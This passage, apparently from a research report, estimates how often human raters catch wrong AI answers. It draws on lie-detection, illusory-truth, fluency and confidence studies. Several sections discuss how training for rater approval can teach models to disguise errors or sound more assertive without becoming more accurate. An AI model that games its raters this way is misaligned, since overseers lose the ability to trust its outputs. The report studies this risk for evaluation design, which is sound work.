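A rater can catch some wrong answers without judging a stranger's honesty. A rater who knows that a treaty dates from 1648 can reject an answer that gives 1658, however well it reads. The rater can also redo a calculation or notice that a conclusion contradicts a premise.

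Experiments suggest that people detect lies far better when they have useful information. Street cites Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010), who found that people detected lies about a crime better when they knew details such as where it had happened and what the thief had taken. He also cites Bond, Howard and others (2013), who found that people who knew a speaker's motive, and could infer from it whether the speaker was lying, were almost always right. The judges were ordinary people, so the improvement came from better information.

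This argument is convincing for any answer that the rater can check, but it doesn't apply to the others. Suppose a rater knows enough to recognise some of the wrong answers and catches every one of those. For the rest, the rater falls back on impressions and does no better than a lie-detection judge. The catch rate is then:

catch rate = share the rater can check + (share the rater cannot check × catch rate from impressions)

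The table applies this formula to two starting figures from the previous section: 48% for a judge who accepts 61% of right answers and 15% for one who accepts 90%.

| Wrong answers the rater can check | Catch rate if impressions catch 48% | Catch rate if impressions catch 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 15% |
| 20% | 58% | 32% |
| 50% | 74% | 58% |
| 80% | 90% | 83% |

As the rater's knowledge covers more of the errors, it soon affects the catch rate more than the choice of lie-detection figure does. If the rater's knowledge covers half the errors, using 48% instead of 15% as the lie-detection figure adds 16 points to the catch rate. Extending that knowledge from none of the errors to half of them adds 26 points with the 48% figure (first column of results) and 43 points with the 15% figure (second column).

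These are best cases, because people don't always use what they know. Blair and colleagues found that the extra information helped only if they encouraged participants to pay attention to it. A rater in a hurry may skim past an error they could have recognised. A rater's overall knowledge of the subject also doesn't reliably predict the share of errors they can check. The model and the rater may both know the familiar parts of a subject well, in which case the errors will be concentrated in the parts the rater knows least.

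### The case that 54% is too high

The opposite argument starts with why a lie might be detectable. Levine explains that many theories of lie detection hold that lying puts a person in a different state of mind from telling the truth. The liar may feel guilty, fear discovery or have to think harder. According to these theories, that state produces visible or audible signs that an observer can use to detect the lie.

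Someone who sincerely believes a false statement has no guilt to conceal and no true story to suppress. Similarly, if a language model produces a wrong answer without any internal indication that it is wrong, we have no reason to expect traces of deception in the text. Levine's explanation for the 54% supports the same conclusion. He attributes it to a few people who lie very badly, and while wrong AI answers may include obvious blunders, they need not include anything that resembles a bad liar's statements.

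Losing the signs of lying has a limited effect, because they help raters so little. If they disappeared completely and d′ fell from 0.24 to 0, a rater who accepts 61% of right answers would catch 39% of wrong ones, down from 48%. A rater who accepts 90% of right answers would catch 10% of wrong ones, down from 15%.

Training could have a larger effect, because it changes which wrong answers the rater sees. RLHF makes answers that raters would reject less common. If raters easily spot one kind of error but miss another, RLHF discourages the first kind much more than the second. We would then expect approvals to rise with hardly any rise in correctness, as Wen and colleagues found.

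The catch rate can change even when the raters stay the same. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain an obvious error and another 50 a subtle one, and that raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Let through | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Training corrects 40 obvious errors | 10 | 50 | 18 | 42 | 30% |
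| Training turns 40 obvious errors into subtle ones | 10 | 90 | 26 | 74 | 26% |

The catch rate falls by at least 20 points whether training corrects the obvious errors or disguises them. But raters let through fewer wrong answers than before when training corrects the errors, and 50% more when it disguises them. A lower catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become more misleading.

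Human liars also adapt to their audience, which makes them partly comparable to trained models. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, interviewers told people suspected of theft at the outset that their fingerprints were on a briefcase. The liars invented innocent explanations, which observers could not distinguish from true ones. But a liar adapts to one listener at a time, whereas training adjusts a model to thousands of recorded judgements. Raters could therefore do worse than the lie-detection average. If they consistently preferred some feature that was more common in wrong answers, they would accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and d′ would be negative.

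### Statements made without regard for truth

A wrong AI answer may resemble a careless remark more than a lie. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, and suggested in 1986 that it does more harm than lying because people tolerate it more readily. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) reports three experiments in which Petrocelli, Rice and Curran tested part of this idea.

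In the first, 204 students rated how true 42 statements were on an 11-point scale. Half the statements were false. The researchers attributed the statements to an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter, and explained the difference between the last two. Students rated the same statements as truest when they were attributed to the average person, less true when attributed to the bullshitter, and least true when attributed to the liar.

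The second experiment, with 293 students, tested whether the timing of a warning matters. The students read a set of statements and later rated the truth of those and some new ones. Some learned before reading that the author had included lies or had disregarded the truth. Others learned this only afterwards. The early warning weakened the tendency to believe familiar statements for both kinds of author. After the late warning, students corrected their ratings if the author was a liar but continued to believe the repeated false statements of an author who had disregarded the truth. A third experiment, with 318 students, found the same pattern even though everyone knew that exactly half the statements were false.

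That third result is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of Street's account, in which the share of false statements people expect determines their leaning. The students expected the same share from both authors but still treated them differently. The author's attitude to truth also seems to affect how readily people dismiss a statement.

These results do not show that raters will accept more from a model than lie-detection judges accept from strangers. Those judges faced strangers who might or might not be lying, not known liars, so the closest match in the first experiment is the average person, whom students believed more than the bullshitter. Raters might accept less than the lie-detection figures imply if they think of a model as careless with facts, or more if they think of it as a reference book. Petrocelli also points out that the experiments tested descriptions of the source,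 and that the students never saw anyone behave with indifference to the truth. On this evidence, an evaluator who plans to warn raters about unreliable answers should do so before they start reading.

### Adjusting the starting figure

The lie-detection figure applies best to answers a rater cannot check. For these, a d′ between 0 and 0.24 is a reasonable first estimate, and the catch rate depends mostly on how many right answers the rater accepts. The figure is too pessimistic for answers within the rater's knowledge, so an evaluator should estimate what share of the errors are of this kind. If the model was trained for the approval of similar raters, d′ may even be below 0.

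| Cause | Does it apply to written AI answers? | Effect on the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signs of lying | Yes, and a sincere error may have none | Slightly lower, by 5 to 9 points in the examples above |
| Suspicion of speakers who seem incompetent | Rarely, because polished text seldom gives that impression | Lower, because raters accept more of everything |
| Truth bias | Probably, but its strength depends on what raters expect | Lower if they expect few errors, higher if they expect many |
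| No access to facts | Only for answers outside the rater's knowledge | Higher, roughly in line with the share of errors the rater can check |
| Adaptation to the judge | Yes, if training rewards approval | Lower, with no floor that lie-detection research can supply |

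## Allowing for fluency: statements that are easy to read seem truer

Most AI answers are polished, which also makes them easy to read and understand. Psychologists call this ease *fluency*, and many experiments suggest that people take it as a sign of truth. If raters do the same, they will accept more wrong answers than we would predict from the lie-detection figures. How much an evaluator should allow for this depends on where the ease comes from. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer in most experiments, but showing it in clearer colours or wording it more concretely has had little or no effect in the larger recent experiments.

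### Why people might treat ease as evidence

True statements tend to agree with one another and with what people already know, which makes them easier to process. Ease is therefore a reasonable clue to truth, but people often can't tell where it came from, as a referee explains in the *Peer Review File* for *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026). The paper pooled the research on repetition, but a clear print font also makes a statement easy to read, and readers may mistake that ease for coherence or general agreement.

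*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a preprint, formalizes this idea in a model. If a source usually tells the truth, believing its statements more when they are repeated makes a person's beliefs more accurate overall, though it also causes some errors. The model predicts that repetition increases belief less where most statements are false. In an online experiment with 4,947 participants, repetition did have a much smaller effect when most statements were false. A majority of participants in that condition showed no effect, and some believed repeated statements less.

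However, Ye and colleagues found that the proportion of true statements in an experiment did not change the size of the effect. Both results could hold if people adjust for fluency only when they notice that a source is unreliable, which is hard to notice with obscure trivia. A rater judging a good model has little reason to adjust, since most of its answers are right.

### How much repetition adds

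Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, ran the founding experiment. Students rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible claims, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, was true or false. Few of them would have known the answers. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false claims, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The students gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some of the claims appeared in every session. Belief in the repeated claims rose over the sessions, whether they were true or false, while belief in the others stayed the same.

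In most later experiments, participants first read some statements, often while rating how interesting they are, and then judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. The illusory truth effect is the difference between their truth ratings for the old and new statements. In a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times, the second encounter increased belief the most, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Illusory truth effect*.

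According to Ye and colleagues, a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, by 0.53 standard deviations. Ye and colleagues' own analysis covers 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. It included suspiciously few small studies with weak or negative results, perhaps because researchers had left some unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), though they caution that the correction is less accurate when results vary as widely as these do.

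The 0.37 effect is measured mainly in units of the spread of participants' average ratings, so an evaluator can't convert it directly into a number of missed errors. An average over many statements varies less than a verdict on one. Treating 0.37 as a shift in a rater's cut-off therefore probably overstates the effect, but it gives a rough upper limit. The table shows how that shift, and a smaller one of 0.10, would affect raters with the lie-detection d′ of 0.24.

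| Shift towards "accept" | Catch rate if the rater would otherwise accept 61% of right answers | Catch rate if the rater would otherwise accept 90% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 13% |
| 0.37 | 34% | 8% |

An evaluator who needs a better conversion could calculate it from individual verdicts. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes an open collection of these verdicts from 59 studies and 12,249 participants. The evaluator could use it to measure how much more often people accept a false statement they have seen before than a new one.

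### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Ye and colleagues found that much depends on what happens when people first meet a statement:

| First encounter with the statement | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard it | 0.47 |
| Participants did another task, such as rating its interest | 0.42 |
| Participants judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
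| Researchers indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
| Researchers indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

Raters who check each answer for correctness most resemble the participants who judged truth from the start. The confidence interval for the effect of repetition on that group runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so repetition may not have affected them. This protection may not last, though, since Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it had disappeared after about two days.

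The negative figure in the last row means that participants found repeated statements less believable than new ones if researchers had indicated that the repeated ones were false. Telling participants some time later that a statement was false seemed to have the strongest effect (−1.12), while attaching a label such as "disputed" had no reliable effect (0.04). Those two figures are based on only seven and five effect sizes, respectively.

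General warnings made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition. The effect was 0.34 in studies that warned participants before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 in studies that did not. It was 0.38 with a warning just before the final judgement and 0.37 without one. This conflicts with Petrocelli, Rice and Curran's finding, described in the previous section, that an early warning weakened belief in repeated statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning may add little if participants already know they must judge truth. Their comparison is incomplete, because they could not establish whether participants had received an early warning for 162 of the 366 effect sizes. Warning raters early still takes little effort, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it to cancel the effect of repetition.

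### A change in leaning more than in skill

Repetition might lead people to accept more statements, whether true or false, or it might make true and false statements harder to tell apart. Ye and colleagues' results suggest a general rise in acceptance. The effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference was not statistically reliable. If the pass rates for right and wrong answers rise by similar amounts on the d′ scale, raters catch fewer errors but their d′ hardly changes.

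Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used response times to study how this happens. Their method, diffusion modelling, assumes that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a limit for "true" or a limit for "false". Evidence can build up faster in one direction, or the person can start closer to one limit. The model separates the time spent reading the statement and making the response from the time spent deciding.

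In the first experiment, 75 people judged new and repeated statements ten minutes and one week after the first reading. Repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster, moved the starting point towards "true" and shortened the time for reading and responding. These effects were smaller after one week than after ten minutes.

In another experiment, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions they had already seen. When Stump and colleagues modelled only the time spent on the answer, the shift in starting point remained but evidence no longer built up faster. The faster build-up reappeared when they included the time spent reading the question, which suggests that people began weighing the evidence while reading the question.

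Faster evidence would improve raters' skill if it led them sooner to "true" for right answers and to "false" for wrong ones. But in these experiments, repetition strengthened the evidence for "true". In signal detection theory, making every answer seem truer by the same amount has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the cut-off for judging an answer true.

### Whether knowledge protects

The previous section's estimates assumed that raters catch every error they know enough to recognise. Fazio and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2015, when they found that repetition increased belief even in statements on subjects participants knew about. Their results fitted a fluency-first model better than a knowledge-first one. In the fluency-first model, people may call a statement true because it is easy to read, without consulting their memory, whereas in the knowledge-first model they search their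 memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing useful.

The catch rate depends on whether the rater relies on knowledge or fluency first. Suppose a rater can check half of the wrong answers and catches 48% of the others from impressions, for a catch rate of 74%, but would accept one answer in five on fluency alone. If knowledge comes first, fluency affects only the answers the rater can't check, and the catch rate falls to 69%. It falls to 59% if fluency comes first, because the rater then also accepts some errors they could have recognised.

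Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, challenged the fluency-first explanation. They argued that people recall a fact more easily when they read a statement that matches it than one that contradicts it. They therefore revised the knowledge-first model to let people use their knowledge less often on false statements than on true ones. The revised model explained seven earlier datasets about as well as the fluency-first model. They also questioned how much participants in the 2015 study had known, since a false statement counted as "known" if 60% of people in a preliminary test had judged it correctly.

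They then ran two experiments of their own. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible false statements and obviously implausible false statements. Repetition increased belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible false ones and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, unlike the fluency-first model.

In the other experiment, 126 students saw a helpful or irrelevant hint before each statement. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Helpful hints greatly improved the students' accuracy but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, although its predictions still differed significantly from the data.

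The evidence now favours knowledge coming first, at least when the knowledge is clear. But repetition slightly increased belief even in the implausible statements, so the evidence doesn't show that knowledge removes the effect. In both experiments, repetition increased belief in true statements more than in false ones, so there is no sign that it made the two harder to tell apart.

Shechter and Klauer also point out that Fazio and colleagues tested participants' knowledge by showing them the true and false versions of a statement together, which is easier than judging one version alone. A rater who picks the right answer from a pair might accept the wrong one if it appeared by itself. An evaluator who estimates raters' knowledge from paired comparisons could therefore overestimate how many errors they will reject when they see answers one at a time.

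### Colours, wording and fonts

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the effect of ease of reading without repeating statements. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city was in, such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read on a white background (blue or red) and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones more often. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

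Even that small effect is now in doubt. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the colour contrast of statements in two online experiments. Participants read high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them truer. An unexpected switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements didn't affect truth judgments either, though it had in an earlier experiment. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

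The reported effect of concrete wording was also much smaller when the experiment was repeated. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people were more inclined to believe that a poet "wrote" a play than that the play "is by" the poet. Across their statements, concrete wording increased belief by 0.48 standard deviations, but the experiment had only 46 participants. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated it with 246 people in classrooms and 220 online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

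Some psychologists have suggested using difficult text to make people think more carefully. In a well-known experiment with 40 people, participants solved more counterintuitive maths problems when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of more than 7,000 people. Average scores out of three were 1.43 with an easy font and 1.42 with a hard one.

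When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know that the story is about Noah. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found that people noticed this kind of error more often when the question was printed in a difficult font. With the difficult font, they also gave fewer correct answers to questions that contained no error, so they may have become more doubtful of everything. Making AI answers harder to read might likewise help raters catch more wrong answers but also lead them to reject more right ones.

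### Applying the findings to raters

These experiments used short statements, many of them trivia, while an AI answer can run to several paragraphs and make many claims. Applying the results to raters is therefore an extrapolation, and the case for it is stronger with repetition than with style. Wen and colleagues found that approvals rose after training, but we can't tell from this how much fluency contributed, because training can also change many other things.

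A developer who samples several answers to one question and gives them all to the same rater exposes that rater to repetition. A false claim that recurs in the answers may seem more familiar, and so more believable, by the fourth. Different wording probably won't prevent this. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between statements repeated word for word (effect size 0.36) and in paraphrase (0.63, from only 16 effect sizes). Raters may also have met a popular misconception many times before seeing it in a model's answer.

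A false claim that recurs more often than the true ones is especially harmful, because repetition then raises the pass rate only for wrong answers. For a rater who accepts 61% of right answers and has a d′ of 0.24, a shift of 0.10 for wrong answers only would reduce d′ to 0.14. A shift of 0.37, the upper limit, would reduce it to −0.13, and the rater would accept wrong answers more often than right ones.

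An evaluator can reduce this risk by sending answers that contain the same claim to different raters. If one rater must see them all, the evaluator can ask whether each answer is correct before asking about style or helpfulness, because the experiments suggest that judging a claim's truth helps most when the rater first sees it. Telling the rater when a claim has turned out to be false should also help with later answers that repeat it.

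If every answer is equally easy to read, raters can't use fluency to tell right answers from wrong ones, though it may still lead them to accept more of both. This increase could be smaller than expected if people judge how easy an answer is to read by comparing it with others. The referee of Ye and colleagues' paper notes that repetition has a larger effect when people judge repeated and new statements together than when every statement is repeated. Ye and colleagues could not confirm this, because only five of their effect sizes came from experiments that didn't mix the two.

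Fluency could do more harm if wrong answers used to be more awkwardly written than right ones. Raters could then have used awkward writing as a sign of error, and training that removed it would lower their d′.

An evaluator should also avoid counting the effect of fluency twice. If the evaluator measured the pass rate on right answers using equally polished text, that rate already includes any extra willingness to accept smooth prose. The evaluator can then calculate the catch rate from that pass rate and a d′ of 0.24, with no further deduction for style. Without such a measurement, a shift of 0.10 is a reasonable trial value for repeated claims that raters judged for correctness the first time. The shift of 0.37 is better used as a pessimistic limit for claims they first read for another purpose.

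## Allowing for confidence: assured answers seem more accurate

Readers tend to take a writer's confidence as a sign that a claim is right, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This is often sensible, since people who are sure of something are usually right more often than people who are guessing. But it helps a rater only if wrong AI answers sound less sure than right ones.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested the heuristic with two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated how likely several stocks were to rise in value. One adviser was moderate, with reasonably realistic estimates, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, college students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought this adviser knew more. In the third, confidence also affected how many correct predictions they believed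 each adviser had made. An evaluator therefore can't count on removing the effect by asking raters "Is this correct?" instead of "Which do you prefer?"

### When a confident mistake costs credibility

Confidence can also count against a source. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The magazine The Psychologist describes one of their experiments, in which people compared two witnesses to a car accident. People first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

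MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney attribute the reversal to what people know about the source. Without other information, people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Once they have evidence of how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy, they rely on that instead.

So judges penalize overconfidence only if they discover the error, connect it with how sure the source sounded, and remember it next time. Raters rarely get that chance, because they usually go on to the next answer without seeing an answer key. They can't tell the wrong answers they accepted from right ones, so a rater who catches 15% of wrong answers learns nothing from the other 85%. Raters also may not know which model wrote an answer, in which case they can't connect the model's mistakes with its later claims.

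Raters can learn to doubt a model's confident answers only from the errors they already catch. For example, a chemist who sees a model make confident mistakes about chemistry may start to doubt its confident answers about history.

### How well people judge an AI answer from its wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. The two main experiments had 301 participants, recruited online in the United States. For each of 40 questions, participants saw a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

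Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from a small version of GPT-4o, and were told not to look anything up. The models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, because Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many that the models were unsure about.

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to the word "true". Participants never saw these numbers.

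In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues first checked *calibration*, how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On multiple-choice questions, the gap was 26 and 29 percentage points for people and 10 and 15 points for the models' own confidence. On trivia, it was 17 points for people and 14 for the model. Most of the human error on the multiple-choice questions was overconfidence. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence, because participants could not know that these were harder for the models than usual.

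That explanation doesn't apply to the second measure, *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and found 59% to 60% for people and 75% to 78% for the models. If the usual bell curves apply, those figures correspond to a d′ of 0.32 to 0.37 for people and 0.94 to 1.10 for the models. The participants were only slightly better than lie-detection judges, whose d′ of 0.24 corresponds to 57%.

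Participants' own knowledge contributed little. On the multiple-choice questions they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging the answers. These results fit the earlier estimate that raters who can't check an answer have a d′ not far above 0.24.

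### Longer explanations

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (typically 24 to 34) or only the statement of confidence (typically 9).

People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in the right answer in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% of pairs with none, and the data favoured no real difference. Length therefore seems to make raters more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. A model that writes longer explanations than another may get a higher approval rate without being more accurate.

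In this experiment, every question appeared with all three levels of confidence, so a "sure" answer was no more likely to be right than a "not sure" one. The 54% for long explanations corresponds to a d′ of about 0.14, less than half the value for ordinary explanations in the first experiment. The participants and explanations were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect a drop if people relied on tone when it was unrelated to accuracy.

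### Assertive and hedged answers

The choice of phrase can have a very large effect on whether people rely on an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this with trivia answers:

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
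| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages rise in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be chance.

Raters also report fewer errors in assertive answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts to estimate the true error rates.

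| Style | Texts in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes that every error the crowd workers reported was real. If some were false alarms, the true catch rates were lower. The sample of 300 was spread across all the styles, so the researchers' error rate for each style is rough. Even so, crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The instructions told the crowd workers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so they should have done better than unaided raters.

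Assertiveness probably wasn't the only cause. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Crowd workers also had trouble separating factual accuracy from their general impression of a text. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a text written for a different request, the workers reported more factual errors, even though irrelevance doesn't make a text's facts less accurate.

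The models in this study are several years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but its findings about raters are more likely to last. A text's assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with its overall quality score, so a model trained on such scores could learn to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues saw early signs of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF and which was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

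Hedging has the opposite effect on readers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Some of these participants saw no hedges, while for others a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but".

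| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Of the two groups that saw hedges, only the "I'm not sure" group differed reliably from the group that saw AI answers without hedges. Because half the AI answers were wrong, the two percentages in each row give a rough estimate of how often people accepted wrong answers. That estimate fell from about two-thirds without hedges to about half with "I'm not sure", while people still accepted nearly all the right answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the improvement to people relying less on wrong answers.

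An unaided rater probably wouldn't gain as much. The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. But participants could follow links or search the internet, and the "I'm not sure" group reported searching more often for hedged answers (34%) than for unhedged ones (23%). Some said the uncertainty prompted them to check. A rater who can't check can only become more sceptical, and will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

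### How much a model's confidence could tell a rater

A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers. How well a model can do this depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed measurements of this for factual questions. In most of them, a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one in 70% to 85% of pairs, or a d′ of roughly 0.74 to 1.47. One study they cite averaged 79% over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

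A rater who relied only on this confidence and accepted 90% of right answers would catch between 29% and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 15% at the lie-detection d′ of 0.24. Honest confidence could therefore help a great deal, but at the lower end of the range, a rater would have to reject about half of the right answers to catch 80% of the wrong ones. Some errors would also be almost impossible to catch this way, because models can be highly confident and wrong.

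Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but raters can't use its confidence to identify the wrong answers. So an evaluator can't infer from a developer's claim of good calibration how much a model's confidence would help raters.

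A model's confidence can be too high throughout and still be higher for right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow users' requests. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 3.7 percentage points, but the calibration error rose by 13.1 points. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. These results show that a chat model's confidence is often too high, but they don't show that it is useless for ranking answers.

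Raters can use this information only if they receive it in a form they can interpret. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only judgements from their second experiment in which the answer said "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was moderate and "sure" when it was high.

| Source of the answers | Model's own confidence | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
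|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, small version | 78% | 59% | 69% |

The percentages measure how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. With matched wording, people's d′ rose to between 0.55 and 0.72. For a rater who accepts 90% of right answers, that would raise the catch rate from about 17% to between 23% and 29%.

The estimate is somewhat optimistic because nobody in the experiment saw only matched wording, and the researchers set the boundaries between the three phrases at the levels that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the boundaries they tried was 65%, still better than the 59% for ordinary explanations.

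Matched wording didn't help participants choose better answers themselves. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to replace it with. This matters less for a rater, who only has to reject the answer.

Showing a model's stated confidence may help less if it is nearly always high. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that five models overestimated by 20% to 60% the chance that their answers to reasoning questions were right. In a second experiment, people answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the answer made them more accurate but increased their overconfidence by 4.2 percentage points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. Even the answers that Sun and colleagues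 classed as low-confidence had a stated confidence of 80% to 90%, which few readers would take as a warning.

More encouragingly, they found that people and models were mostly unsure about different questions. The correlation between human and model uncertainty was only 0.08, so raters could learn something from a model's confidence that they wouldn't have noticed themselves.

### What tone does to d′ and to the pass rate

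A confident tone can make a rater's judgments less accurate in two ways. If every answer sounds equally sure, the rater loses a cue that might have separated right answers from wrong ones. If tone varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy, it will mislead a rater who pays attention to it.

The table below compares these cases for two raters who both accept 90% of right answers. One has the lie-detection d′ of 0.24 from everything except tone, and the other has the d′ of 1.5 from the first section. In the first row, tone alone has a d′ of 0.70 and is independent of the rater's other impressions, and the rater weights it optimally. In the last two rows, the rater gives tone as much weight as everything else combined.

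| Tone of the answers | d′ of the less skilled rater | Wrong answers accepted | d′ of the more skilled rater | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer when right | 0.74 | 71% | 1.66 | 35% |
| Always equally sure | 0.24 | 85% | 1.50 | 41% |
| Unrelated to accuracy | 0.17 | 87% | 1.06 | 59% |
| Slightly surer when wrong (0.3 standard deviations) | −0.04 | 91% | 0.85 | 67% |

An unrelated tone lowers d′ because it adds random variation to the rater's impressions, which widens the two bell curves while their peaks stay the same distance apart. With equal weights, both curves become √2 times as wide, so d′ falls by about 30%.

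The less skilled rater gains most from an honest tone and loses little from a random one. For the more skilled rater, a random tone is much worse than a uniform one, and raises the share of wrong answers accepted from 41% to 59%. Instructions to ignore tone would therefore be most useful to raters who know the subject, if they can follow them.

When every answer sounds confident, raters probably also accept more of them, both right and wrong, as they do when answers are polished. This shift would lower the catch rate even if d′ stayed the same, but the table leaves it out. Hedging every answer would have the opposite effect.

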